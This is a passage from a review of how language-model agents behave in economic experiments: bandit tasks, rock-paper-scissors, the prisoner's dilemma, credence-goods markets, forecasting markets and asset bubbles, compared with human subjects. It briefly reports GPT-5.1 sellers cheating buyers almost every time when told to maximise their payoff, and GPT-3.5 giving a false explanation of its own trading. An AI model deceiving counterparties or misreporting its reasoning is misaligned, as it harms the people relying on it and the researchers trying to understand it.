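Similar averages can hide different behaviour. In one version of the task in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), both options paid out about a quarter of the time, so it made no difference which one the agent chose. People chose the first option 49% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 18 points between individuals. With the most random settings, Gemini 2.5 averaged 50%, but the standard deviation between runs was 36 points, so many runs must have favoured one option heavily. With temperature at zero, the average was 61% and the standard deviation was 44 points,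 close to the largest possible, so most runs stuck almost entirely to one option.

GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek took the same test. All three models almost always chose the first option in the list to start, and often stayed with it after an early win. When one option really was better, they chose it heavily and rarely tried the other again.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, separated two ways of exploring. In random exploration, the agent sometimes picks an option that looks worse for no particular reason. In directed exploration, it deliberately picks an option because it knows little about it. People do both. The researchers estimated each from the sequence of choices, using the formula

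*P(k) ∝ exp{β[Qₖ + φSₖ + ρLₖ]}*,

where *Qₖ* is the estimated value of option *k*, *Sₖ* is the uncertainty about that value, and *Lₖ* is 1 if the agent chose *k* in the previous round and 0 otherwise. A low *β* means more random exploration, a high *φ* more directed exploration, and a high *ρ* a stronger habit of repeating the last choice.

For example, suppose one option has an estimated value of 60 with an uncertainty of 2, and another has a value of 58 with an uncertainty of 6. With *β* = 0.17 and *φ* = 0.87, close to the human estimates, a person who had chosen neither in the last round would choose the second, less familiar option 56% of the time. With a human-like *ρ* of about 5.4, someone who had just chosen the first option would choose it again 66% of the time.

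In the simpler of two tasks, people and models had ten rounds to find the better of two options with fixed average payoffs. When they answered immediately, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 explored more randomly than people and showed little directed exploration. Asking them to think out loud made all three behave more like people. Among models with a built-in reasoning mode, Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the human estimates when it had a large reasoning budget. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its high reasoning setting, showed less random and more directed exploration than people. Some models thus resembled people in how they chose as well as in their results, though only over ten rounds.

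The resemblance mostly disappeared in a 300-round task with four options whose average payoffs drifted. These payoffs started at 20, 40, 60 and 80 and tended to move towards 50, so the option that started at 80 fell, on average, to about 65 after 42 rounds. An agent that settled on it early had to keep checking the others to see whether one had become better. People did this at a fairly constant rate and came closer than any model or standard algorithm to the payoff from always choosing the best option.

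The models concentrated on a few options early, typically most strongly around round 50, and adjusted only after plenty of evidence that the payoffs had changed. Reasoning reduced their losses substantially, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 came close to the human level. But o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the reasoning models whose exploration Zhang and colleagues estimated, showed almost no effective directed exploration. The similarity to people was in the total result, not in how the models reached it. With only 15 runs per model and 31 people, small differences in this task mean little.

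Changing the temperature had no systematic effect on how the models explored. Like the auction results, this suggests that more random output does not make an agent learn more like a person.

### Adapting to an opponent

An opponent in a repeated game can exploit an agent's rigid habits, whereas the payoffs in a bandit task don't depend on what the agent is likely to do next. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) had six models play rock-paper-scissors and the prisoner's dilemma, using the procedures of earlier human experiments. The models were GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1.

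In the rock-paper-scissors game, a win with rock earned 4 points and a win with paper or scissors earned 3. Because of this difference, the Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, is to play paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. The instructions didn't give the exact point values, so players had to learn them from the results. Neither people nor models found the equilibrium, and both played the three moves about equally often.

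Their responses to wins and losses differed more. After a loss, many of the models "downgraded" over 60% of the time, switching to the move that their last move would have beaten, such as from rock to scissors. People had a wider mix of habits. Some repeated their move after a win and changed it after a loss, while others did the opposite.

The researchers tested whether players could adapt by matching them with two programs. After a win or a loss, each program followed a simple rule 80% of the time. One repeated its move after winning and upgraded after losing, meaning it switched to the move that beats the last one. The other downgraded after winning and repeated its move after losing. The table shows average wins minus losses.

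| Opponent's rule | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Stay after a win, upgrade after a loss | +2.0 | +4.5 |
| Downgrade after a win, stay after a loss | +6.4 | −6.4 |

The models' habit of downgrading after a loss can explain both results. Suppose a model plays rock and loses to paper. The first program will probably play paper again, so the model wins by switching to scissors. The second program will probably switch from paper to rock, which beats scissors, so the model loses again. If both sides continue like this, the model keeps losing. It could escape by upgrading to paper after the loss and then staying with paper while it kept winning. People moved towards this strategy, repeating a winning move over 20 percentage points more often against the second program, while the models barely changed their behaviour.

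Reasoning did not help against the second program. DeepSeek-R1 did worst, with 20 more losses than wins over 50 rounds, and o1 had 6 more losses than wins. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the only model to come out ahead, by less than one win. Each model played each program only three times, so the individual scores are rough, but the models' success against the first program evidently came more from a lucky choice of opponent than from learning.

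In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation paid each player 65 and mutual defection paid each 35. If only one player defected, the defector got 100 and the cooperator got 10. After each round, the game continued with a known probability. At a probability of 0.75, it lasts four rounds on average. Against an opponent who cooperates until the first defection and then always defects, cooperating throughout earns 4 × 65 = 260 on average, while defecting throughout earns 100 + 3 × 35 = 205. At 0.5, defecting is slightly better, earning 135 on average compared with 130 for cooperating. A player who understands the incentives therefore has more reason to cooperate at 0.75 than at 0.5.

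| Probability of another round | People | All models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 33% | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 38% | 100% | 48% | 2% |
| 0.75 | 38% | 38% | 99% | 37% | 1% |

When the probability of another round was 0.75, the models' average cooperation rate was almost identical to people's. But this average combines a model that nearly always cooperated with others that almost never did. GPT-4o was close to the human rate at 0.75, yet it cooperated more at 0.5, where there was less reason to. People's cooperation roughly quadrupled as the probability went from 0 to 0.75. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the only model whose cooperation rose both from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 0.75, and its total increase was only from 62.5% to 65.9%.

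The wording also affected how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated. A game with no chance of a second round is the same as a game that lasts exactly one round, but the model cooperated every time under the first description and 37.5% of the time under the second. People cooperated about 9% and 10% of the time, respectively. Zheng and colleagues suggest that mentioning the future at all may trigger cooperation in the models.

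A reasoning model from 2026 did better at repeated games when it had a suitable procedure. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) proves that agents eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium in an infinitely repeated game if they learn their opponents' strategies from the history of play and come to respond almost optimally to what they have learned. The proof does not cover some games without a stable pair of fixed moves, such as rock-paper-scissors.

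Kang then had the open model Qwen 3.5-27B play against copies of itself in five games, including the prisoner's dilemma. One version of the agent predicted the opponent's next move and responded to it. Another picked a plausible hypothesis about the opponent's whole strategy and chose the plan that would do best against it. As the theory predicts, looking one move ahead was often enough to reach an equilibrium of the single-round game. Sustaining an outcome that depended on future rewards required planning against the opponent's whole strategy.

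This result shows what a 2026 model can do with help from the researcher's program, which prompts it to consider the opponent's strategy and plan ahead. Equilibrium play isn't evidence of human-like learning, because people in the experiments above settled into habits that an equilibrium player wouldn't have.

### Markets where sellers can cheat

Some of the same problems appear in a market simulation with a newer model. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) used GPT-5.1 as both buyers and sellers of credence goods, which are services such as car repairs where the buyer can't judge what was needed. Four buyers each had a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and four sellers could diagnose it. A treatment that solved either problem cost the seller 6, and one that solved only small problems cost 2. A buyer whose problem was solved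 earned 10 minus the price, and a buyer who stayed out of the market received 1.6.

Without rules against cheating, a selfish seller gives everyone the cheap treatment and charges the higher of its two advertised prices. The treatment then works half the time, so a buyer who pays *p* earns 5 − *p* on average. With whole-number prices, entering is worthwhile only if *p* is at most 3.

When the market ran once, GPT-5.1 sellers with no stated objective charged an average of about 8 for the expensive treatment, and no buyers entered, which was the correct choice at those prices. The market then ran for 16 rounds with a history of past results. When sellers were told to maximise their own payoff, the price of the expensive treatment fell to between 4 and 6, and almost all buyers entered from the fourth round onwards. These sellers still cheated almost every time.

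The buyers had evidently learned to respond to falling prices, but not to the sellers' incentives. Even at a price of 4, a buyer who is cheated can expect to earn only 1, less than the 1.6 from staying out. In the version where buyers could recognise individual sellers, the four buyers together earned about $55 over the 16 rounds, compared with the $102 they would have earned by never entering.

It is less clear whether recognising sellers hurt buyers. Buyers who could not recognise sellers earned $160. Erlei and Meub attribute the difference to reputation, but an uneven draw of problems probably accounts for much of it. Sellers used the cheap treatment almost every time in both versions, and it should have solved half the problems in each. The reported prices and incomes imply that it solved about 69% without recognition and 48% with it.

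Erlei and Meub compared their results with an earlier experiment in which people played nearly the same market. Without rules or recognition, human buyers entered 73% of the time, and GPT-5.1 buyers with no stated objective entered 77% of the time. Other averages differed more. Human sellers gave too little treatment for 73% of big problems, while GPT-5.1 sellers intended to do so almost every time. Active human sellers served 1.5 buyers each on average, compared with 3.0 for active agent sellers, because the agents mostly clustered around the lowest price. Since the comparison covers only averages, the similar entry rates don't show that people and agents entered in the same way or for the same reasons.

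The sellers' instructions affected their honesty much more than experience did. When the prompt told sellers to care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, they gave too little treatment for about 2% of big problems. When sellers had no stated objective and buyers could recognise them, this cheating rose by about 0.4 percentage points per round over the 16 rounds.

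## What happens when the agents' own decisions move the price?

A market price depends partly on what traders expect it to be, whereas a newsvendor's order doesn't affect demand and players' expectations don't affect a slot machine's payouts. An agent that studies past market prices is therefore studying the combined effects of its own forecasts and everyone else's. Economists isolate this feedback in learning-to-forecast experiments, in which participants only predict a price and the average of their predictions goes into the formula that sets it.

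### One forecasting rule in two markets

In 2009, Peter Heemeijer, Cars Hommes and two co-authors published an experiment with two such markets, in which groups of six people forecast the price for 50 rounds. One market works like a market for crops. If farmers expect a high price they plant more, and the larger harvest pushes the price down:

*p = (20/21)(123 − average forecast)*.

The other works like a stock market, where traders who expect a high price buy and so push the price up:

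*p = (20/21)(average forecast + 3)*.

Economists call these negative and positive feedback. Each formula also adds a small random shock. The equilibrium is 60 in both markets, since a forecast of 60 gives a price of (20/21) × 63 = 60 before the shock.

Suppose all six participants start with a forecast of 50 and from then on expect the last price to repeat, which economists call naive forecasting. Without the shocks, the two markets develop like this:

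| Round | Forecast, negative feedback | Price | Forecast, positive feedback | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 69.5 | 50.0 | 50.5 |
| 2 | 69.5 | 50.9 | 50.5 | 50.9 |
| 3 | 50.9 | 68.6 | 50.9 | 51.4 |
| 4 | 68.6 | 51.8 | 51.4 | 51.8 |

With negative feedback, the price alternates above and below 60, and with positive feedback it rises slowly toward 60 from below. In both markets, the distance from 60 is the same and shrinks by 1/21 each round, so it halves in about 14 rounds.

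The forecasters' earnings are very different, though. A forecast earns 1,300 − (1,300/49) × error² points, or nothing if the error is 7 or more. With negative feedback, the naive forecasters miss by 19.5 in the first round and earn nothing for 22 rounds. With positive feedback, they miss by less than 0.5 and earn almost the maximum, although the price is just as far from equilibrium. Forecasters in the positive-feedback market earn points for agreeing with one another, whether or not the price is near equilibrium. This illustrates Simon's point that how well a simple rule works depends on the environment.

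People also often extrapolate. If the price has risen from 50 to 53, someone who expects two-thirds of that rise to happen again will forecast 55. If everyone in the positive-feedback market forecasts this way, the price swings die out when the fraction of the last change they expect to repeat is below 1.05 and grow when it is above.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as forecasters

*Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) reports an early version of this experiment with language models. In March and April 2024, the researchers ran each market for 50 rounds with six agents, either all GPT-3.5 or all GPT-4. In the prompts, they told the agents which kind of feedback the market had and asked them to write their reasoning before each forecast.

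The researchers summarised each forecaster's habits with the equation

*forecast = α₁ × last price + α₂ × own last forecast + (1 − α₁ − α₂) × 60 + β × last change in price*.

A naive forecaster has an *α₁* of 1 and zero for every other coefficient. The coefficient *β* measures how strongly a forecaster follows trends. For people, it averaged 0.67 with positive feedback and 0 with negative feedback. The estimates for GPT-4 were close to these values in both markets. GPT-3.5 also followed trends only under positive feedback, but more strongly than people did.

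The prices matched less well. With negative feedback, people brought the price to 60 within about ten rounds. GPT-4 needed 10 to 15 rounds and GPT-3.5 about 25, with swings that sometimes grew before they shrank. With positive feedback, the human price kept swinging around 60. GPT-3.5's price also swung widely but took much longer to reverse direction, and GPT-4's soon settled slightly above 60.

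With negative feedback, the estimates put all the agents near the naive rule of forecasting the last price. This doesn't fit the closing discussion, where del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call the agents less naive than people. But the estimates also call for some caution, because they leave out the early rounds, before most forecasts had come within 5% of the market price. Once a market has settled, the last price, the agent's own last forecast and 60 are nearly the same number, so the equation can barely distinguish a naive agent from one that always answers 60. GPT-4 probably did better than copying the last price in the early rounds, since copying takes 14 rounds to halve the gap between the price and 60.

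The agents also differed less from one another than people did. With positive feedback, the human participants formed two groups. People in one group started from the last price and added the trend, and those in the other adjusted their own earlier forecasts. Among the agents, no distinct group started from the last price.

In one of GPT-3.5's markets, the price climbed for many rounds and then fell, and the agents' written reasoning doesn't explain the turn. In round 39, one agent stopped the rise by cutting its forecast by 2.5, even though it wrote that it expected the price "to rise further". The researchers attribute the lower number to the high temperature setting, so a random draw seems to have ended this bubble.

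### How much the memory window matters

How human-like GPT-4 looked depended much more on its memory window than on its temperature. With a window of three or five earlier answers, its markets settled in both feedback conditions. With a window of one, neither condition settled, and under negative feedback the forecasts stayed so far from the price that the researchers could not estimate *β*.

The agents could always see every past price and all their own past forecasts. The window only controlled whether they also saw the reasoning behind those forecasts. So GPT-4 had enough information to notice that the price was jumping back and forth, but apparently did not use it well when it couldn't see its earlier reasoning. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues recommend a window of at least three, which is sensible for these two models. But choosing the window because it gives human-like prices makes the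 resemblance weaker evidence about the model.

*Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, found that the window made little difference to newer models. It tested windows of 0, 2 and 4 at three temperatures on three of its 15 models. Gemini 3 Flash forecast 60 under every setting. The small open model OLMO-Instruct never produced a bubble, and Qwen3-14B produced one in 56 of 58 runs. These models evidently behave consistently in this market without rereading their reasoning, although the experiment included only positive feedback and neither of the two older models.

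### From small swings to bubbles

*Machine Spirits* recreates a human experiment from 2008 in which prices rose far higher than in the 2009 markets. A share pays an average dividend of 3 per period and cash earns 5%. Its fundamental value, the price implied by the dividends and the interest rate, is 3/0.05 = 60. The price is

*pₜ = (average forecast of pₜ₊₁ + 3)/1.05*,

and since 1/1.05 is 20/21, this is the positive-feedback formula again. The agents don't see the formula, but they know the dividend and the interest rate, so they can work out the value of 60.

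Bubbles start much more easily in this design than in the 2009 market because agents have to project any trend over two periods. At time *t*, they know prices only up to *t* − 1 and have to forecast *t* + 1. If they start from the last known price and add a fraction of its last change for each of the two periods, price swings grow once that fraction exceeds about 0.53, compared with 1.05 in the 2009 market. At people's average of 0.67, swings would therefore shrink in the 2009 market but grow in this one.

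The price still tends towards 60. To hold it at 300, the average forecast has to be 312, because the dividend of 3 is a poor return on 300. Forecasters must keep expecting increases to stop the price falling. The program also rejects forecasts above 1,000, which limits the price to about 955, but agents learn of the forecast limit only when they try to exceed it.

Saxena and colleagues count a bubble when the price stays above 300, five times the fundamental value, for at least three periods in a row. They ran six agents of the same model together for 50 periods and repeated this 6 to 20 times per model. The table compares the five models that formed bubbles, and three of the others, with the six human groups from 2008.

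| Forecasters | Runs with a bubble | Average peak price | Periods to reach peak | Periods to lose half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 5 of 6 | 790 | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| OLMO-Think | 17 of 17 | 954 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 of 20 | 919 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| o3-mini | 6 of 6 | 913 | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| o3 | 6 of 6 | 810 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6 of 15 | 428 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 of 6 | 95 | | |
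| GPT-5 Mini | 0 of 6 | 61 | | |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 of 6 | 60 | | |

Gemini 2.5 Flash also settled on 60. The remaining six models, including GPT-4.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-7B, behaved more like GPT-4o mini. Their prices fluctuated within a modest range but did not form a bubble or settle on 60.

Forecasts in these wandering markets were often biased, not just rational with some noise added. The researchers tested each agent for bias by checking whether the actual price equaled the forecast on average, whatever the forecast was. Among GPT-4o mini and the six models like it, at least 79% of agents failed, compared with 69% of people and 75% of Qwen3-14B agents. None of the Gemini 3 Flash agents failed.

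Some bubbles are consistent with rational expectations. If all forecasts are correct, the price formula implies that *pₜ₊₁ − 60 = 1.05(pₜ − 60)*, so a price above 60 can keep rising as long as its gap from 60 grows by exactly 5% a period. At that rate, a gap of 10 would need 92 periods to reach the ceiling of 955. The human groups took about 16 periods to reach their peak, and most of the models took half as long. Almost all the bubbles clearly grew faster than 5% a period. For o3, only one bubble in six passed the statistical test for faster growth, but its prices still climbed to about 810 in eight periods, so the test probably had too few observations.

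Saxena and colleagues regard Qwen3-14B as the closest match to people. Its bubbles were roughly the right size, with an average price 325% above the fundamental value, compared with 240% for people. But human bubbles built up slowly and collapsed in about three periods, whereas Qwen's rose quickly and then took almost nine periods to lose half their height. Using Qwen3-14B to study how quickly a crash unfolds would therefore give a misleading answer.

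o3's bubbles burst about as fast as people's, but o3 also identified the original paper when the researchers showed it the instructions and asked where they came from. So did GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1. None of the four guessed how high the bubbles went, and two of them forecast 60 or close to it even though the famous result is a bubble, so they were not just repeating the published prices. Still, o3's resemblance to people is weaker evidence than that of Qwen3-14B, which showed no sign of recognising the experiment.

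### Why reasoning can cause a bubble

Reasoning usually moved models towards the textbook answer in the budget and gambling tasks. In this market it had the opposite effect on Qwen3-14B, which lets users switch its reasoning on and off. All 20 runs with reasoning on produced a bubble, compared with none of the 40 runs with it off. Reasoning was the only difference between the two sets of runs, so it caused the bubbles.

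Without reasoning, 90% of agents still made biased forecasts, so they weren't rational. They just lacked the means to extrapolate aggressively. Reasoning lets a model fit a curve to the price, or calculate its percentage growth and project that forward. To check this, Saxena and colleagues left reasoning off and added a prompt that suggested quadratic and exponential trends. Bubbles then formed in 52% of 40 runs.

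GPT-5 Mini and the two Gemini models also reason, but they worked out the fundamental value of 60 and forecast that instead. The researchers suggest that bubbles form only when a model is willing to make bold forecasts and has middling ability, enough to extrapolate a curve but not to anchor on the fundamental value. They measured ability with tests of science, mathematics and programming, and boldness by showing every model the same gently rising prices. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on only fifteen models, five of which form bubbles.

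The models that forecast 60 can't simply be called rational, because each played against five copies of itself. If all six forecast 60, the price is 60 and every forecast is perfect. The test doesn't show what a model would forecast if the others were wrong.

### When different models share a market

Saxena and colleagues put six different models in one market. Two form bubbles on their own (Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think), two wander (Gemma 3 and a small DeepSeek-R1 model based on Llama), and two forecast at or near 60 (Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini). Of 50 runs with these six models, 52% produced a bubble. In 12% of runs, the price was fairly calm for the first 25 periods and became turbulent only later.

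Markets made up of a single model always ended the same way, except with Qwen3-32B, but markets that mixed models ended in different ways. This variety came from the differences between the models rather than the randomness of their output, because the results were still split when the researchers lowered the temperature to 0.3.

The bubbles also show that the models adapted to each other. If Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini had kept forecasting 60, the price could not have risen above about 655 even if the other four models had forecast the maximum of 1,000, but it rose well above that.

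The adaptation was easier to see in a second set of markets, where five Qwen3-14B agents shared a market with one Gemini 3 Flash or one GPT-5 Mini agent. Every run produced a bubble. Gemini and GPT-5 Mini both began by forecasting 60, but they switched to following the trend when inaccurate forecasts hurt their earnings. GPT-5 Mini switched cautiously, averaging the trend with the fundamental value for a while. Gemini soon started predicting the other participants' forecasts and basing its own on them.

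| Sixth agent | Its earnings per period | Qwen agents' earnings | Periods to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 536 | 388 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 320 | 406 | 9.2 |

With six Qwen agents, the price took 6.6 periods to peak. GPT-5 Mini slowed the bubble but earned less than the agents causing it. Gemini earned more than those agents and made the bubble sharper. The lower earnings of the agent that steadied the price are a reason to doubt that adding more capable agents will, by itself, stabilise a market.

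This is more adaptation than most of the older models showed in rock-paper-scissors, but part of it may come from memory. Gemini sometimes referred to the pricing formula, which was not in its instructions, so it had information about the market that the Qwen agents lacked. Even Gemini was far from perfect foresight, which would have earned 1,300 points a period.

### Buying and selling a share worth 14

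In the forecasting markets, a formula sets the price from the agents' forecasts. In trading markets, the agents place buy and sell orders and can lose money by acting on a bad forecast. Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams showed in 1988 that people produce bubbles in such markets even when they know what a share will pay.

The version that researchers have given to language models uses a share that pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 each period with equal probability, or 0.7 on average. Cash earns 5%. After the last period, the organisers buy back every share for 14. Just before that period, a share is worth its expected dividend plus the buyback price, discounted by one period:

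*(0.7 + 14)/1.05 = 14*.

The same calculation, again with a next-period value of 14, applies to each earlier period, so the fundamental value is 0.7/0.05 = 14 throughout. A trader who pays 20 and keeps the share earns an average of 3.5% in dividends instead of 5% on cash, and loses 6 at the end, so paying 20 makes sense only if somebody else will pay more.

In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran this market for 30 periods with 20 copies of one model at a time, using six models from 2024 or earlier. They also ran 19 markets with people. The price in the human markets averaged 31, more than twice the fundamental value of 14. Most of the LLM markets stayed much closer to 14. Henning and colleagues concluded that LLM agents should not be used to replace human traders or to pilot experiments with people.

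Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, used almost the same market, with 20 periods and 14 models. They concluded that LLM agents reproduce well-known human biases, which together produce bubbles. The table shows the average squared distance of the price from 14 in some of the single-model markets.

| Traders | Henning and colleagues | Ouyang and Sui |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | 18.5 |
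| GPT-4o | 0.79 | 27.6 |
| Grok-2 | 17.3 | |
| GPT-3.5 | 26.4 | |
| DeepSeek V3 | | 0.001 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o mini | | 106.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | | 113.8 |
| Average human market | 429.8 | |

The squared distance of 26.4 for GPT-3.5 looks too high. It corresponds to a typical price of about 19, but in the same paper's price summary, GPT-3.5's average is 16.5 and its maximum is 20.

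The two sets of results conflict less than their conclusions do. Even the worst model in Ouyang and Sui's experiment, Llama 3.1 70B, produced about a quarter as much mispricing as the average human market. Six of their 14 models scored below 0.5, which is as close to textbook pricing as anything Henning and colleagues found. Ouyang and Sui had no human traders of their own, so "human-like" in their paper mostly refers to the direction of a bias, while Henning and colleagues looked at its size.

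The very low scores may also be misleading. In the DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 markets, all 20 agents had nearly identical portfolios, which suggests that they hardly traded. When no buy order matches a sell order, the program reports the midpoint between the highest buy offer and the lowest sell offer as the price. A price of 14 in such a market may mean only that the agents quoted prices around 14 without trading.

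### Selling winners and chasing trends

Ouyang and Sui's first finding is a disposition effect, the tendency to sell investments that have gained value and keep those that have lost value. An agent whose shares were worth more than their average purchase price was 5 percentage points more likely to be a net seller. With controls for the agent, round, market run and the agent's own price forecasts, the difference was 3.3 points.

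A rational trader in this market would sell above 14 and buy below it, whatever the shares had cost. The finding is hard to interpret because Ouyang and Sui also value the four shares that each agent starts with at 14. An agent that has bought no others therefore has a gain only when the price is above 14, which is when it should sell anyway. A cleaner test would compare agents that face the same price but bought their shares at different prices.

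The evidence for extrapolation is stronger. With all controls included, a 10% rise in the latest price was associated with a forecast return over the next ten periods about 4 percentage points higher. Agents that relied on the value of 14 would have forecast a fall after the price rose above it. Recent price changes had more influence than older ones, as with people. *Extrapolation and Miscalibration in LLM Stock Return Forecasts* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern outside simulated markets. Language models shown the past returns of real stocks forecast that trends would continue, although the returns of individual stocks tend to reverse.

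But extrapolating isn't always a mistake, or a sign of bias, when the other traders do it too. In Ouyang and Sui's markets, as in the 1988 human experiment, the price tended to rise after periods when traders bid for more shares than they offered. In the forecasting market, Gemini 3 Flash earned more once it stopped forecasting 60.

Ouyang and Sui also report that the agents act on their forecasts more consistently than people do. Surveys of real investors find that those who expect higher returns hold only slightly more shares. In the simulated market, an agent whose forecast return for the current period was 10 percentage points higher was 5 to 7 points more likely to be a net buyer. The link is clear, but the comparison with people is loose because the surveys measure the share of a portfolio held in stocks, while this experiment measures whether an agent was a net buyer. Real investors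 also face fees, taxes and other demands on their time. The human traders in Henning and colleagues' markets would be a much better comparison because they made the same kinds of forecasts and orders as the agents.

The answer format may account for some of the link. Each agent writes its forecasts before its orders, and Ouyang and Sui suggest that the forecast influences the order because a language model's next words depend on the text it has already written. Researchers could check this by asking for the orders first.

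Some agents' notes suggest they knew the price was too high. Ouyang and Sui had a DeepSeek model score the notes from 0 to 1 for 20 possible motives. When the price was above 14, the scores rose by 0.21 for knowingly buying an overpriced share to resell it and by 0.18 for following momentum. If the notes are accurate, these agents were speculating, not miscalculating the share's value. But GPT-3.5 gave a false explanation at the top of its bubble, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on such notes.

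### Models, measures or prompts?

The two trading experiments used mostly different models, which explains part of their disagreement. Even a small version change can matter a great deal, as the gap between Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 shows. But newer versions don't always price better. In Ouyang and Sui's experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a squared distance of 27.3, worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 18.5.

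Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did about 35 times worse in the later experiment. Differences between models can't explain this unless the two teams used different releases under the same name, and the measure can't explain it because both experiments used the same one. However, how serious the bubbles sound depends on the definition of a bubble. Ouyang and Sui count any period with a price above 14. *Machine Spirits* requires a price of at least 70, so even the average human market would not count as a bubble.

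This leaves the design of the markets and the prompts. Ouyang and Sui's prompt calls the agent rational and states that the share is worth exactly 14 at all times, whereas Henning and colleagues gave the dividend, interest rate and buyback price and left the agent to calculate the value. Stating the value should have made prices more accurate in Ouyang and Sui's later experiment, but they were less accurate.

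Other differences could work in the opposite direction. Ouyang and Sui's prompt lists only the last three periods of prices, which may make a recent rise stand out more. Henning and colleagues also kept orders within a set price range each round, while the later order format only requires a price above zero. Chance may also have contributed, since the earlier experiment had only three markets per model. Nobody has yet run the same models under both prompts, which would be a simple way to test these explanations.

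Trading markets with a mix of models are as hard to predict as mixed forecasting markets. Henning and colleagues ran three markets with all six of their models together, and the price stayed near 14 in two of them and formed a bubble in the third. In Ouyang and Sui's experiment, Llama 3.3's average squared distance rose from 0.05 in markets with only its own copies to 8.3 in markets shared with another model.

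### Prompts that inflate or shrink a bubble

Ouyang and Sui then tried to change the size of the bubble by changing the traders' prompts. For each of the 20 motives, they wrote one instruction that encouraged it and one that discouraged it, and gave every trader in a market the same instruction. They describe the results as scores for the motives, but the numbers only make sense as average prices. Without an added instruction, the average price was 16.96, about 3 above the fundamental value.

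| Motive | Encouraged | Discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in a new era | 22.53 | 14.91 |
| Following momentum | 22.28 | 15.44 |
| Buying to resell at a higher price | 22.02 | 15.44 |
| Extrapolating past prices | 20.15 | 14.73 |
| Selling winners | 15.22 | 16.45 |
| Fear of losses | 14.09 | 16.80 |

The strongest encouragement nearly tripled the overpricing, and the most effective discouragement removed about three-quarters of it. All 20 discouraging instructions lowered the average price, though fewer than half did so clearly. Only four of the encouraging ones clearly raised it, and encouraging fear of losses almost eliminated the bubble.

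Ouyang and Sui propose that regulators could require such instructions in commercial trading agents, but their experiment gives only limited support for this. The instruction against momentum, for example, tells agents to prioritize the constant fundamental value, which the original prompt had already stated. In a real market, nobody can write the correct price into the prompt. A trading firm would also have little reason to keep the instruction if its agent steadied the price but earned less than its rivals, as GPT-5 Mini did among the Qwens.

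A researcher who wants to simulate a market with human-like bubbles can move the average price anywhere between about 14 and 22.5 by choosing the instruction, so a good match to one human experiment may reflect the choice of prompt more than the model. Even 22.5 is well below 31, the average price that people reached without any encouragement in Henning and colleagues' markets.

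## How do LLM agents compare with agents that follow written rules?

Long before language models existed, economists simulated markets with rule-based agents, which behave according to a formula the researcher writes. In an agent-based model, many such agents interact, and their combined decisions produce outcomes such as inflation. Replacing the formula with a language model lets agents react to events that nobody wrote a rule for, but researchers can no longer read the rule the agents follow.

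### One household, two designs

*EconAgent* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2023) compares households run by a language model with households that follow written rules in the same simulated economy. The language model was GPT-3.5, so the results are dated, but the design is still a convenient example. The economy has 100 households and runs for 20 years in monthly steps. Each month, a household decides whether to work and what share of its savings and income to spend. A worker produces 168 units of goods a month, one for each hour worked. Wages and prices rise when households want to buy more goods than there are, and fall when they want to buy fewer.

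One rule-based household follows a formula adapted from a 2013 model by the economist Matthias Lengnick. If *P* is the price of goods, *s* the household's savings and *z* its income, it spends the share

*(P/(s + z))^β*,

where *β* is a number between 0 and 1 that the researchers set to 0.1. Suppose goods cost $25 a unit, and the household has savings of $3,200 and earns $4,200 a month. Leaving taxes aside, it spends (25/7,400)^0.1, or about 57%, of its $7,400. That comes to roughly $4,200, so its savings stay the same. If it stops working, it has only the $3,200 and spends about 62% of that, or $1,970.

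The LLM household gets a prompt instead. In one example, GPT-3.5 is given the role of a 40-year-old professional athlete in New York with savings of $12,456 and an expected monthly income of $84,145. The prompt also gives the tax brackets, last month's spending, the price of goods and the interest rate. The model is told to return two numbers between 0 and 1: the agent's willingness to work and the share of its money it will spend. The program uses the first as the probability that the household works that month. The model's input also includes its exchange from the previous month, and every quarter it writes a short reflection on the economy.

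No formula in the program links this household's savings to its spending, so researchers have to estimate the link from its decisions. Li and colleagues did this separately for each of 100 agents, using the agent's 240 monthly decisions. Savings had a statistically significant effect on the spending share of all 100, while the interest rate had one for only 49. With Lengnick's formula, researchers can see how much savings affect spending before the simulation starts.

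### Cost, repeatability and the Lucas critique

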